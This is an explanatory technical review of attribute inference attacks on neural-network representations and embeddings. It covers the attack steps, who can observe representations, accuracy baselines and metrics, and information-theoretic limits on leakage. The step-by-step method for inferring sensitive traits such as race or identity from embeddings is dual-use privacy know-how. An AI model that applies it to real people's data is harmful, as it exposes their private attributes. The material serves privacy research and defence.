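# Attribute inference attacks on learned representations: recovering what the task never needed

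## What the attack is and who can carry it out

An attribute inference attack on a learned representation recovers information about a model's input from the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer. Each layer of a neural network transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next layer, until the last layer gives the answer. The intermediate lists often contain more information than the answer needs, and someone who obtains one can train a separate classifier to recover that extra information without ever seeing the input. For example, they may be able to infer a person's race from a network that classifies faces by gender. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) reduces the attack to four lines of pseudo-code. It calls the cause "overlearning", which means that a model learns to recognise attributes that are not part of its training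 objective.

The attack matters in practice because many systems now send or store these numbers in place of the original photo or text. The numbers are often called an embedding, especially when the model is built mainly to produce them. Song and Raghunathan (2020) warned in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* that an embedding can seem safer to share than raw data because it is "simply a vector of real numbers".

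### Digits on coloured backgrounds

In *Contrastive Learning and Adversarial Disentanglement for Privacy-Aware Task-Oriented Semantic Communication*, Erak, Alhussein and Tong (2024) studied small devices that send compressed data to a server by radio. In one test, the model has to name digits from a version of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, that has coloured backgrounds. The device runs two convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, and another layer that compresses the result into a short list of numbers. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels in three colour channels, or 2,352 numbers, and in their main comparison the device sends at most 64. The server runs three more layers on these numbers and produces ten scores, one for each digit. Suppose someone receives the same numbers, but never the image, and wants to know the background colour.

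The encoder E, the part of the model on the device, turns an input x (here the image) into a representation z = E(x) (here the 64 numbers). The rest of the model is a classifier that takes only z as input. The split between the two is a choice, because a network has a representation at every layer. An adversary attacks whichever representation they can see.

The digit is the task label, y, which the developers trained the model to predict. The background colour is the attribute, s, which the adversary wants to infer. Colour is task-irrelevant here because it doesn't affect which digit the image shows, but a task-irrelevant attribute can still correlate with the label. If most sevens had red backgrounds, anyone who knew the digit was a seven could make a good guess at the colour without an attack. This is one reason an attack's accuracy means little without a baseline.

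The adversary also needs auxiliary data, meaning inputs whose attribute they already know. This data is easy to make for coloured digits, because anyone can colour a background, but for faces or private messages, getting it is the hardest part of the attack.

### The attack, step by step

The adversary has observed one representation, z₀, of an image they cannot see. In Song and Shmatikov's procedure they then do the following.

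1. They pass every auxiliary image x through the encoder and record the output E(x).
2. They pair each output with the colour of the image it came from. The result is a table with one row per image: 64 numbers and a colour.
3. They train an attack model on the table. It takes 64 numbers and predicts a colour.
4. They apply the attack model to z₀ and read off its prediction.

Step 3 is ordinary supervised learning, and the encoder stays unchanged throughout. The attack can succeed only if the representation retains some information about colour. If the encoder had removed all of it, images on red and images on green would produce the same distribution of 64-number lists, and no attack model could do better than guessing. A failed attack doesn't prove that the information is absent, because a better attack model or more auxiliary data might have recovered it.

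The attack model can be small. Song and Shmatikov used two layers of 256 and 128 units, with an auxiliary set half the size of the original training set. Erak and colleagues' adversary inferred colour using a network with the same design as the server's digit classifier.

Half a training set is a lot of data to give an attacker. Song and Raghunathan used the same procedure on text with only 10 to 50 labelled examples per class. Their adversary collects a few public comments by known authors, computes their embeddings, trains a classifier on them and applies it to the embedding of an anonymous text. They chose the small numbers partly for realism, since labels for sensitive attributes are hard to get. They also argued that an adversary with plenty of labels is just doing supervised learning rather than carrying out an attack. They were interested in the case where the encoder, trained on far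 more data than the adversary could ever collect, has already learned most of what is needed to infer the attribute.

### What the adversary needs

Song and Shmatikov's attack requires only the observed representation, some auxiliary data, and black-box access to the encoder, meaning the adversary can submit an input and get its representation back. The adversary does not need the original input, the model's weights or the task label, and the auxiliary data can come from a different dataset than the input under attack.

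*ML-Doctor* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021), a comparison of four kinds of attack on image classifiers, tested whether having some of the model's training data helps the adversary. One adversary had part of the training data, and another had separate data from the same distribution. Against a standard image network on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, attack accuracy was 0.719 with the real training data and 0.726 without it, so the real data gave no advantage. Both adversaries had data that resembled the target's, so this result is weak evidence about auxiliary data from a quite different source.

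Papers disagree about whether query access is enough. Liu and colleagues class attribute inference as a white-box attack, one that requires full knowledge of the model, and so does *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). The answer depends on what a query returns. An ordinary interface to the digit model would return a digit and perhaps ten scores, so an adversary who wanted the 64-number representation would need access to the model's internals. If the encoder ships in a phone app, the adversary may be able to extract it from there. By contrast, a commercial embedding service returns the representation to any customer who requests it. Calling the attack "black-box" is accurate when the interface returns the representation, but otherwise understates the access the adversary needs.

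The adversary needs this particular encoder because the 64 positions have no fixed meaning. If the developers trained the same network again from a different random start, red might show up as high values in different positions, and an attack model trained on one version would produce nonsense on the other. The adversary avoids this by passing the auxiliary images through the target's own encoder.

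An adversary who cannot do that has to get the pairs of step 2 some other way. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) describes the obvious route, in which the attacker obtains attribute labels for some of the people whose representations have leaked, then matches each label to the right representation. The matching is difficult because a leaked table of vectors may not include names.

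Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, describe an attack on text embeddings that needs no queries to the target encoder and no labelled examples. The adversary has a set of vectors from an unknown encoder, knows something general about the documents behind them, such as their language, and has a second encoder of their own. The adversary trains a translator from the unknown vector space to the known one, without needing any document's vector in both spaces. The training rewards translations that look statistically like real vectors in the known space, return to their starting point when translated back, and keep the similarities between documents. The adversary then embeds the names of candidate attributes, such as a list of topics or diseases, with the known encoder and picks the names closest to each translated vector.

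The translator's accuracy depends heavily on the documents. For one pair of encoders, the true counterpart was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated vector for 95% of texts like those used in training, but for only 8% of patient records. For another pair, the figure fell from 99% to 60%. An adversary therefore no longer strictly needs query access to attack text embeddings, but the attack works less well without it, and the loss seems to be greatest on specialised material such as medical records.

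### Who is in a position to see representations

In split inference, the user's device runs the first layers of a model and a server runs the rest, as when a device sends a server its representation of a coloured digit. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) describes this as two functions: the client computes a representation z from the input x and transmits it, and the server computes the prediction from z. Developers split models partly to spread the computing load and partly for privacy, since the raw input never leaves the device. But the server's operator still receives a representation of every input, by design.

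Security papers usually assume that this operator is "honest but curious". In *What Does the Server See?* (2026), a paper on split language models, the server follows the protocol, returns correct answers and works only from what it legitimately receives, so the user sees no sign of an attack. Such an operator has often supplied the app, including the encoder, which makes step 1 trivial.

Stored embeddings put more people in the same position. Search engines, recommendation systems and chatbots that look up documents before answering compare texts by their embeddings, which they keep in vector databases. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) point out that some organisations may keep only the embeddings to comply with data-minimisation policies, and may be holding recoverable text without realising it. They note that an adversary might get a vector from the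 database itself, a memory cache, traffic between services, or breached storage. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) considers a database hosted by an outside company, where the adversary is an insider at that company or someone who obtains the data in a breach. In both papers the adversary can also send their own texts to the embedding model, which for a commercial service requires only an account.

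The remaining group is ordinary users who receive more than a model's answer. Many interfaces to leading language models return scores, known as logits, for the 20 most likely next words. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) treats these scores as a compressed representation of the input and finds that they can contain information about an image that is unrelated to the user's question. In the digit example, the ten scores would be the equivalent. They can hold much less information than the 64 numbers, but the adversary needs no special access to see them.

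### Why researchers use colour

A digit's background colour isn't sensitive, but it works as an example because the attack procedure doesn't use the attribute's meaning. If race replaces colour in step 2 and faces replace digits, the other steps stay the same. Song and Shmatikov ran the attack this way to infer race from a model that predicts gender from a face, and to infer the author's identity from models of written reviews.

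Colour is also convenient for experiments because the researcher assigns it to each image, so the labels are exact and any link between colour and digit is deliberate. In data about real people, attributes are correlated with one another and with the task. Atashin, Gündüz and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Leakage*, coloured their digits red, green or blue, and studied the attribute's bias and its correlation with the task label as separate factors. They also wanted an arbitrary attribute because they assume that the designer does not know what the adversary wants. A designer who protects gender, for example, may face an adversary who is after identity or facial expression. Atashin and colleagues require only that the attribute takes a limited set of values, and on that view a background colour is as good a test as any.

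Trying to recover a planted background colour is a good test of whether an encoder drops what it does not need, but a much weaker guide to how badly a system would expose race or identity. A background colour covers most of the image and is about as simple a signal as an image can contain, whereas identity depends on fine detail, so an encoder might remove colour easily and identity only with difficulty. A defence that hides one obvious, planted attribute may also fail on a faint one that correlates with the task.

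### Attacks that resemble it

In membership inference, the adversary already has an input and wants to know whether it was in the training data, so the attack concerns the privacy of that data. Attribute inference from a representation concerns the input that a user submits later, as Song and Raghunathan note, and it works just as well on images that were not in the training data.

Reconstruction, or inversion, aims to recover the whole input. In the digit example, that means recovering the picture, whereas an attribute attack only needs to recover "green". Elaasar and Lopes reconstructed 47.4% of a set of short health-related prompts word for word, ignoring capitals, from the embeddings of a current OpenAI model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit model explanations, treats attribute inference as partial inversion but argues that the two need different measures of success.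 A faithful reconstruction also reveals the attribute, but a representation with too little information to reconstruct a recognisable picture can still reveal the colour.

Attribute inference on representations is easily confused with an older attack of the same name. *Robust Privacy* (2026) traces the older attack to work on a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, where an adversary combined the recommended dose with known facts about a patient to infer genetic markers. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, study the version aimed at training records. The adversary knows most of a person's record, tries each possible value for the missing field, and looks at how the model responds. They found that such attacks, when they used only the model's outputs, rarely revealed anything an adversary could not infer from population statistics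 without the model. That finding does not apply to an adversary who has only a representation, because they have no partial record to complete.

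## How attack accuracy is measured and what it says about privacy

To measure how much a representation leaks, a researcher runs the attack on data whose attributes they already know and counts the correct guesses. The attack's accuracy depends on several choices in the setup, and a reader can conclude little from it unless they know how well the adversary could guess without the representation.

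### Setting up the test

The researcher fixes the layer whose output the adversary sees, the attribute, the attack model and the auxiliary data, then trains the attack model and tests it on inputs that neither it nor the encoder saw in training. A large attack model can memorise its auxiliary data and score close to 100% on it even if the representation contains nothing about the attribute, so accuracy on that data doesn't measure leakage. The test inputs should also be new to the encoder, because the people at risk in split inference are those who submit new inputs, and an encoder may represent its own training images differently.

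Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, ran this test on 13,143 photographs of faces, each with yes/no labels such as "smiling". They gave 20% of the photographs to the adversary as auxiliary data, then used four-fifths of the other 10,514 to train the model and the rest for testing. In each experiment, one label served as the task and another as the attribute under attack. They averaged the results of five runs of each experiment because random choices in training shift the score a little.

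### What the adversary could have guessed anyway

Suppose that half of the digit images from the previous section have a red background, a third have a green one and a sixth have a blue one. Guessing "red" every time gives 50% accuracy. This is the majority baseline, and an attack on colour must beat it to show any leakage.

Now suppose that colour and digit are related. Among the digits 0 to 4, five images in six are red and the rest are green. Among the digits 5 to 9, one in six is red, half are green and a third are blue. If the two groups are equally common, the overall shares of the colours are the same as before. But the label-only baseline, which guesses the colour from the digit alone, is now right two thirds of the time. It answers "red" for the low digits, which is right five times in six, and "green" for the high digits, which is right half the time.

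In split inference, the server has to work out the digit, so its operator learns whatever the digit reveals about colour, however good the encoder is. Stadler and colleagues call this the fundamental leakage of the task. To estimate it, they built an adversary who sees only the task label and guesses the attribute value that occurs most often with that label in the auxiliary data. They compared this adversary with one who sees both the label and the representation, so any difference between their results comes from the representation.

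### Inference gain

Stadler and colleagues express the comparison as a ratio and take its base-2 logarithm:

inference gain = log₂ (attack accuracy ÷ baseline accuracy)

A gain of zero means the attack did no better than the baseline, and a gain of one bit means it was right twice as often. The table shows gains for the coloured digits, including the gain a perfect attack would reach in each case.

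| Colours and baseline | Baseline accuracy | Attack accuracy | Ratio | Gain | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, majority baseline | 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 0.85 bits | 1 bit |
| Three equally common colours, majority baseline | 33.3% | 60% | 1.8 | 0.85 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, label-only baseline | 66.7% | 90% | 1.35 | 0.43 bits | 0.58 bits |

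The first two rows have the same gain, although their accuracies are 90% and 60%. An attack with 60% accuracy on two equally common colours would gain only 0.26 bits. The first and third rows show the same attack, but its gain halves when the adversary already knows the digit.

Song and Shmatikov inferred whether two cropped heads came from the same photo with 88% accuracy, when always guessing the more common answer would have been right 68.5% of the time. They inferred which of 500 people a face belonged to with only 34% accuracy, but always guessing the most common person would have been right 1.4% of the time. The gains over these baselines are about 0.4 bits and 4.6 bits, so the second attack learned far more despite its much lower accuracy.

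Accuracies can therefore be used to rank two representations only when the attribute, the test data and the attack model are the same for both. Inference gain only partly corrects for differences in baseline. In the first row of the table the attack eliminated four fifths of the guesser's errors, and in the second row two fifths, yet the gain is equal. Anyone comparing different attributes should report the accuracy and the baseline along with the gain.

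### Rare values, balanced accuracy and advantage

Plain accuracy is most misleading when one value of the attribute is rare, which is common for sensitive attributes. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 100 have a certain illness. An attack on their representations flags 150 people as ill, 60 correctly and 90 wrongly. It also correctly leaves 810 healthy people unflagged, so its accuracy is 87%. Calling everyone healthy would have been 90% accurate, so the attack's inference gain is slightly negative. But a person it flags has a 40% chance of being ill, compared with 10% for a person picked at random, and an insurer would pay for that information.

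Balanced accuracy deals with this by measuring accuracy separately for each value of the attribute and averaging the results. Here the attack is right for 60% of ill people and 90% of healthy people, so its balanced accuracy is 75%. When the attribute has two values, giving everyone the same answer always scores 50%. *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022) uses this measure because its data sets are lopsided. In its census data, 90% of the people are white, so an attack on race could reach 90% accuracy by answering "white" every time.

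For an attribute with two values, theorists often prefer to measure the adversary's advantage. *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory* (Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the largest gap any classifier could achieve between how often it answers "1" when the attribute is 1 and how often it answers "1" when the attribute is 0. An advantage of zero means the adversary can only guess at random, and an advantage of one means they can always tell which value is correct.

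The two measures contain the same information. Balanced accuracy averages the rate of correct "1" answers with the rate of correct "0" answers, and the second of these is one minus the rate of wrong "1" answers. It follows that

balanced accuracy = ½ (1 + advantage)

for any given classifier that does at least as well as chance. The attack on the 1,000 people has an advantage of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, which gives 75% again. When the two values are equally common, balanced accuracy and ordinary accuracy coincide, so an accuracy of 80% on a balanced attribute corresponds to an advantage of 0.6.

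Aalmoes and colleagues use the same algebra to find the best attack for an adversary who sees only a model's yes/no decision. The adversary can always guess one value, always guess the other, copy the decision, or reverse it. The first two strategies have a balanced accuracy of 50%. The better of the other two scores ½ (1 + gap), where the gap is the difference between the two groups' "yes" rates. This score is the label-only baseline for a yes/no task, measured in balanced accuracy. If a lender's model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, nobody can infer an applicant's sex from the decision alone with a balanced accuracy above 60%.

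Some researchers balance the test data instead of the score. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026), which is about organisations that train one model on different data about the same people, reports the attack's success rate on a test set with equal numbers of both attribute values. This makes 50% the baseline for every attribute, but it doesn't show how the attack would perform on a real population, where the value may be rare. The attack on the 1,000 people would be right for three quarters of a balanced test set, but most of the people it flagged in the original group were healthy.

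### Why a high score is evidence and a low score is not

If an attack clearly beats the baseline on unseen inputs, someone with the same attack model and auxiliary data can infer the attribute from the representation, regardless of how the encoder was meant to work. Higher attack accuracy means weaker privacy in the sense that a real adversary would be right about a real person more often.

The best possible attack on a representation, called the Bayes-optimal adversary, always picks the attribute value that is most likely given that representation. Its accuracy measures how much the representation reveals about the attribute. No trained attack can be more accurate, so a trained attack's accuracy is a lower bound on leakage. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* defines the success rate of an attack after a stated amount of training separately from the Bayes-optimal rate.

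The bound is uncertain, like any measurement. With 1,000 test inputs, an attack whose true accuracy is 60% will often score anywhere between 57% and 63%. A researcher who tries twenty attack models and reports the best test score will also overstate the leakage a little, unless they choose the model on separate data.

A low attack score is much weaker evidence of privacy than a high score is of leakage. The score may be low because the attack model is too simple, the auxiliary data is too limited, or the attack turns its estimates into answers in a way that lowers the score.

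Aalmoes and colleagues found that a poorly chosen cut-off can make an attack look weak. Their adversary sees a model's output score, a single number, and trains a small network to estimate from it the probability that a person is, say, white. Earlier attacks turned this probability into an answer with a 50% cut-off. On the census data, this gave a balanced accuracy of 0.50 for race, what the attack would get by giving everyone the same answer, which could suggest that the model kept race private. When they instead used the cut-off that best separated the two groups in the auxiliary data, balanced accuracy rose to 0.61 for race and from 0.56 to 0.68 for sex, with no change to the model or its outputs. On another data set, of criminal defendants in Florida, the new cut-off left balanced accuracy for race unchanged at 0.62.

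### What moves the score

The choice of layer matters because each layer computes its output from the layer before. If an early layer has lost the background colour, no later layer can recover it, so the best possible attack cannot become more accurate from one layer to the next. A trained attack may still become more accurate, because a small attack model may struggle to find colour among thousands of numbers in an early layer but find it easily among sixty in a late one.

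Stadler and colleagues attacked three layers of the same network and found slightly more leakage at the lower ones, but the differences were not significant. Song and Shmatikov attacked the last layer before the output, where a network should have kept the least information irrelevant to its task. Attacking this layer is harder, so a successful attack there is better evidence that the whole network leaks. Someone assessing a real system should attack the layer whose output the device transmits or the database stores.

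The choice of attack model can change whether a representation appears to leak the attribute. Stadler and colleagues used a random forest, a classifier in which fifty decision trees vote, because it beat the other classifiers they tried. A weaker classifier would have given a lower accuracy for the same representation. Song and Shmatikov attribute the low accuracies in one earlier study of censored encoders to its use of logistic regression, a very simple classifier. A careful evaluation tries several attack models and reports the result from the strongest.

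More auxiliary data usually makes the attack more accurate, up to a point. An evaluation should use about as much as the assumed attacker would have. A defence that looks effective against an outsider with fifty labelled examples may fail against the company that runs the server, which may have millions. It is therefore more useful to report accuracy for several amounts of auxiliary data than for one.

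### The objection that attribute inference is just imputation

Beating the majority baseline doesn't always mean that a model has leaked anything. Jayaraman and Evans argued this about older attacks on training records, in which the adversary tries to infer one missing field. Statisticians have filled in missing fields for decades by looking at similar records, a method called imputation that requires no access to a model. The fair comparison for such an attack is an adversary who has the same partial record and auxiliary data but no model.

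They tested the objection on two datasets. One, Census19, has about 1.7 million records from a 2019 US census survey, and the model under attack predicts whether a person earns more than $90,000 a year. The other has about 925,000 records of patients in Texas hospitals, and the model predicts which surgical procedure a patient had. They trained each model on 50,000 records.

On race in Census19, the older attacks did worse than always guessing the most common race, which was right for 78% of people. One published attack, which tries each possible race and keeps those for which the model behaves as though it had seen the record in training, was right for 65%. Two attacks that relied only on the model's confidence were right for 6%. On three of the four attributes tested, these three attacks did no better than guessing the most common value. Only an attack that multiplied the model's confidence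 by the imputed probability consistently beat that guess. It was right for 83% on race, but imputation without the model reached 82%, so nearly all of the attack's success came from the imputation.

Jayaraman and Evans argued that average accuracy hides the people most at risk, who tend to have the rare value. They instead had the adversary name the 100 people it was most confident had a particular value, and counted how many did. They also gave the adversary access to the inside of the network. Their white-box attack finds the ten neurons whose activity is most strongly correlated with the sensitive value and uses a weighted average of those neurons as its score. The table gives the share of the 100 named people who had the value, for adversaries with different numbers of auxiliary records. The attack shown combines the neurons with imputation.

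| Value and method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic patients, imputation alone | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Hispanic patients, white-box attack | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Asian people in Census19, imputation alone | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Asian people in Census19, white-box attack | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

An adversary who named people at random would be right about 28% of the patients and 6% of the people in Census19. With 5,000 records, the adversary knows the population well enough that the model adds almost nothing. With 50 records, imputation on the hospital data does worse than chance, while the attack is still right about half the people it names. The imputation figures for Census19 go up as the data shrink from 500 records to 50, which suggests that imputation from so few records is erratic, so any single gap in the table is weak evidence. Overall,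 though, in both collections the model makes up for what the adversary doesn't know about the population.

The information leaked in these experiments mostly reflects patterns in the population and depends little on any one training record. Jayaraman and Evans identified the patients whom the white-box attack exposed and imputation did not, about 39 out of 10,000 in an average run, then removed them from the training data and retrained the model. The attack still exposed about 23 of them, so refusing to contribute a record does not reliably protect a patient from this kind of inference.

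Some researchers hold that learning such patterns is simply science, and that a study showing that smokers get lung cancer harms nobody's privacy. Jayaraman and Evans accept this where the population statistics are public, because the adversary could then make the same inference without the model. Where they are not public, the adversary learns them from the model, and a person whose ethnicity is inferred from them is no better off than if it had been inferred another way.

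### How far the objection reaches

Aalmoes and colleagues divide attribute inference attacks into imputation-based and representation-based attacks. The attacks on training records are imputation-based, and in most of them the attribute is one of the model's inputs. In representation-based attacks, such as the one on the coloured digits, the adversary sees only the model's final output or the numbers in an inner layer, and infers the attribute from how these differ between groups.

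The test that Jayaraman and Evans propose applies to both families of attack but gives different answers. Without the 64 numbers that represent a coloured digit, an adversary knows only how common each colour is, and perhaps which digit the image shows, so they can do no better than the majority baseline or the label-only baseline. Those two baselines therefore serve as the imputation control for a representation-based attack. An attack that beats both has used something about this particular image that population statistics could not supply. It may also matter that the only attack in Jayaraman and Evans's study that clearly beat imputation read the network's internal activity.

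*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversary's advantage as its accuracy on people in the training data minus its accuracy on people in the general population. The paper also describes an alternative, which compares the adversary with the best possible guesser who has the same background knowledge but no model. Yeom and colleagues preferred the first definition because they wanted to isolate the risk that a model creates for the people it learned from. But attacks on representations work on new inputs. If an attack is equally accurate on training data and new inputs, its advantage under the first definition is zero even when it is always right, so only the second definition suits split inference.

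The objection still applies when the adversary has information beyond the representation. A server's operator may have a customer's name, postcode and language, any of which can be a good predictor of ethnicity. An attack that infers ethnicity from a face representation with 80% accuracy adds little if the name alone gives 78%. *SoK* calls for comparing an attack both with guessing the most common value and with what an adversary could infer from correlated features. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* compares its attack classifier with a baseline that doesn't use the representation. Few evaluations could include everything a particular operator knows, so a gain over the majority baseline is best read as the gain for an adversary who knows nothing else about the person.

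When a sensitive attribute is related to the task, a model's decision can itself reveal the attribute. Aalmoes and colleagues attacked the same models twice, once using the yes/no decision and once using the finer score behind it. For sex in the census data, balanced accuracy was 0.58 from the decision and 0.68 from the score, so the score revealed a good deal more. For the Florida defendants, the two attacks did equally well, at 0.57 for sex and 0.62 for race. All the leakage they detected there was already in the decision, so reporting the score less finely would not have prevented it.

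An attack's accuracy might come entirely from the attack model, with the encoder contributing nothing. Song and Shmatikov ran an experiment that bears on this. They took networks trained for one task, retrained them on a small set of examples labelled with the sensitive attribute, and compared them with networks trained from scratch on the same examples. For guessing who wrote a tweet, the retrained network was 13 percentage points more accurate when the labelled set was 2% of the size of the original training data, and 7 points more accurate at 10%. For guessing patients' ages from health records, the retrained network had no reliable advantage, and it was slightly worse at three of the five labelled-set sizes.

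That comparison shows how much an encoder helps an adversary who has few labels. It cannot show that a representation is harmless, because the network trained from scratch reads the original tweet or health record, which the adversary in split inference never sees. An adversary who did see the input would learn nothing new from the representation, since the encoder computes it from the input. The health-record encoder gave the adversary no advantage over training from scratch, yet someone who intercepted only its representations could still infer a patient's age group with 33% accuracy, about twice the majority baseline of 16%.

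## What theory proves about leakage from a representation

A proof can set a limit on how well any attack model could infer an attribute from a representation, including models that nobody has built. Most such proofs measure leakage by mutual information, which doesn't depend on the choice of attack.

### Leakage in bits

Mutual information is a difference between two amounts of uncertainty. The uncertainty about a variable V is its entropy, H(V), which is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the value that occurs. Ten equally likely digits have an entropy of log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, and three equally likely colours have log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The conditional entropy, H(V | W), is the average uncertainty about V that remains for someone who knows W. The mutual information is the reduction:

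I(V; W) = H(V) − H(V | W)

The mutual information between two variables is zero when they are independent and positive otherwise. Here X is the input, Y the task label, S the attribute and Z the representation. I(S; Z) measures how much the representation leaks about the attribute, and I(Y; Z) measures how useful the representation is for the task.

Razeghi, Calmon and colleagues (2022), in *Bottlenecks CLUB*, explain I(S; Z) in terms of an adversary who states a probability for each colour and receives a penalty of log₂(1/q), where q is the probability they gave to the true colour. Without the representation, their best strategy is to state how common each colour is, and their average penalty is H(S). With it, their average penalty can fall to H(S | Z), a reduction of exactly I(S; Z).

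An attack can be accurate even when a representation contains few bits about the attribute. Suppose the attribute is one of three equally likely colours, and the representation stores the correct colour 80% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. It contains only 0.66 of the colour's 1.58 bits, but an adversary who reads it is right 80% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing.

### Two representations with the same task loss

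Suppose images show digits on coloured backgrounds, with ten equally likely digits and three equally likely colours, chosen independently. One encoder stores only the digit, and another stores both the digit and the colour.

| Representation | Bits about the digit, I(Y; Z) | Bits about the colour, I(S; Z) | Bits about the image, I(X; Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit only | 3.32 | 0 | 3.32 |
| Digit and colour | 3.32 | 1.58 | 4.91 |

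Developers usually train a classifier by minimising its cross-entropy loss, which is the penalty above applied to the task label. The lowest loss any classifier can reach from a representation is H(Y | Z), a fact that Zhao, Chi and colleagues (2020) use in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*. Both encoders in the table produce representations that completely determine the digit, so this lowest loss is zero for both. Minimising the task loss therefore does not favour the encoder that hides the colour. A network trained only to name digits might end up like either one, depending on its design and training details.

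### How compression limits leakage

The last column of the table does distinguish the two encoders. Storing the colour takes space, so an encoder that stores as little as possible about the image has to drop it. A short derivation makes this precise for any attribute independent of the task label.

1. The encoder sees only the image, so the representation cannot contain more about the digit and colour together than it contains about the image: I(Y, S; Z) ≤ I(X; Z).
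2. Information about the pair splits into information about the digit plus information about the colour for someone who already knows the digit: I(Y, S; Z) = I(Y; Z) + I(S; Z | Y).
3. The digit alone gives no clue to the colour. Knowing it as well as the representation can therefore only help an adversary, so I(S; Z | Y) ≥ I(S; Z).

Putting these together gives

I(S; Z) ≤ I(X; Z) − I(Y; Z)

If an attribute is independent of the label, the information a representation leaks about it is at most the information the representation holds about the input minus the information it holds about the label. For the digit-only encoder this difference is 3.32 − 3.32 = 0 bits, so no attack on colour can beat guessing. For the other encoder it is 1.58 bits, all of which is information about colour.

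Achille and Soatto (2017) first stated the bound in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*. They call a property a nuisance if it affects the input but is independent of the label, and they prove the bound for representations that keep everything the input reveals about the label. They also show that some nuisance always leaks almost as much as the bound allows, and exactly as much when the input determines the label. Excess information is therefore always about something irrelevant to the label, though that may be the slant of the handwriting rather than the colour.

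This result is the theoretical case for the information bottleneck, a training aim that Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000. The encoder should maximise

I(Y; Z) − β · I(X; Z)

where β is a price per bit that the developer sets. The digit-only encoder scores 3.32 − 3.32β and the digit-and-colour encoder scores 3.32 − 4.91β, so any positive price breaks the tie in favour of privacy. Achille and Soatto proved that as the price falls towards zero, the best representation keeps everything about the label and is as insensitive as possible to nuisances. The developer never has to name colour. A single limit on I(X; Z) restricts every attribute that is independent of the label, which is useful when nobody knows what the adversary wants.

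The bound gives much less protection in practice. An ordinary encoder is a fixed function that gives nearly every image its own list of numbers, so with 60,000 equally likely images, the representation contains roughly log₂ 60,000 = 15.9 bits of information about the image. The excess is then about 12.5 bits, while the colour carries at most 1.58 bits, so the bound does not rule out full leakage of the colour. Bottleneck methods therefore usually add noise to the representation, and they have to approximate I(X; Z), which is hard to compute for a neural network.

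A moderate amount of compression may also leave enough room for the attribute. An encoder limited to 4 bits that keeps the whole digit has 0.68 bits to spare, and a colour that is correct 80% of the time fits into that. Finally, the derivation fails at step 3 if the attribute is related to the label. The general form of the bound has an extra term:

I(S; Z) ≤ I(X; Z) − I(Y; Z) + I(S; Y)

No amount of compression reduces I(S; Y), because it is what the label itself reveals about the attribute.

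### Hiding one named attribute

A company that stores embeddings for many future uses has no single task label to preserve, so it may want to keep as much information as possible about each input while hiding one attribute, such as gender. The privacy funnel formalises this aim by minimising I(S; Z), the representation's information about the attribute, while keeping I(X; Z), its information about the input, at or above some amount u. The information bottleneck instead reduces I(X; Z). The funnel works only for an attribute that the designer has named. Razeghi and colleagues treat both as special cases of one problem with three quantities: the representation's information about the input, the attribute and the useful variable.

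*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives limits for the funnel. An encoder that leaks nothing about the attribute can keep at most H(X | S) bits about the input, the uncertainty about the input that remains once the attribute is known. An encoder that keeps more must leak at least the difference. If an image consists only of a digit and a colour, H(X | S) is 3.32 bits. An encoder that keeps 4 bits must leak at least 0.68 bits about the colour, and the best such encoder leaks at most 1.29 bits. The proofs assume a finite number of possible inputs, each with a definite attribute value. For some data, no encoder can reach the limit.

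*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gives a test for whether an encoder has removed only the attribute. A decoder is trained to rebuild the image from the representation and the true colour. If it rebuilds every image exactly, and the representation is independent of the colour, then no other deterministic representation that completely hides the colour retains more information about the image. The digit-only encoder passes because the decoder needs only the digit and the colour. For photographs, neither condition holds exactly, and independence is difficult to check.

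### When the attribute is related to the label

In the previous section's example, digits 0 to 4 were mostly red and digits 5 to 9 mostly green or blue. The digit carries 0.40 bits of information about the colour, so an encoder that keeps the whole digit must leak at least that much.

*PASS*, a method that replaces private records with substitutes, comes with a theorem that measures the price of leaking less. For a single task, *PASS* (2025) shows that

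I(Y; Z) ≤ I(S; Z) + H(Y | S)

The information a representation carries about the label is at most the information it leaks about the attribute plus H(Y | S), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the attribute is known. In the example, H(Y | S) is 2.92 bits, so an encoder that leaks nothing about colour can keep at most 2.92 of the 3.32 bits about the digit.

One encoder that leaks nothing sends the remainder when the digit is divided by five, so a 3 and an 8 both become 3. The colour depends only on whether the digit is below 5, which the remainder doesn't reveal. The remainder carries log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits about the digit, 70% of the total, but a server that receives it can name the digit correctly only half the time. The best encoder that leaks nothing carries between 2.32 and 2.92 bits.

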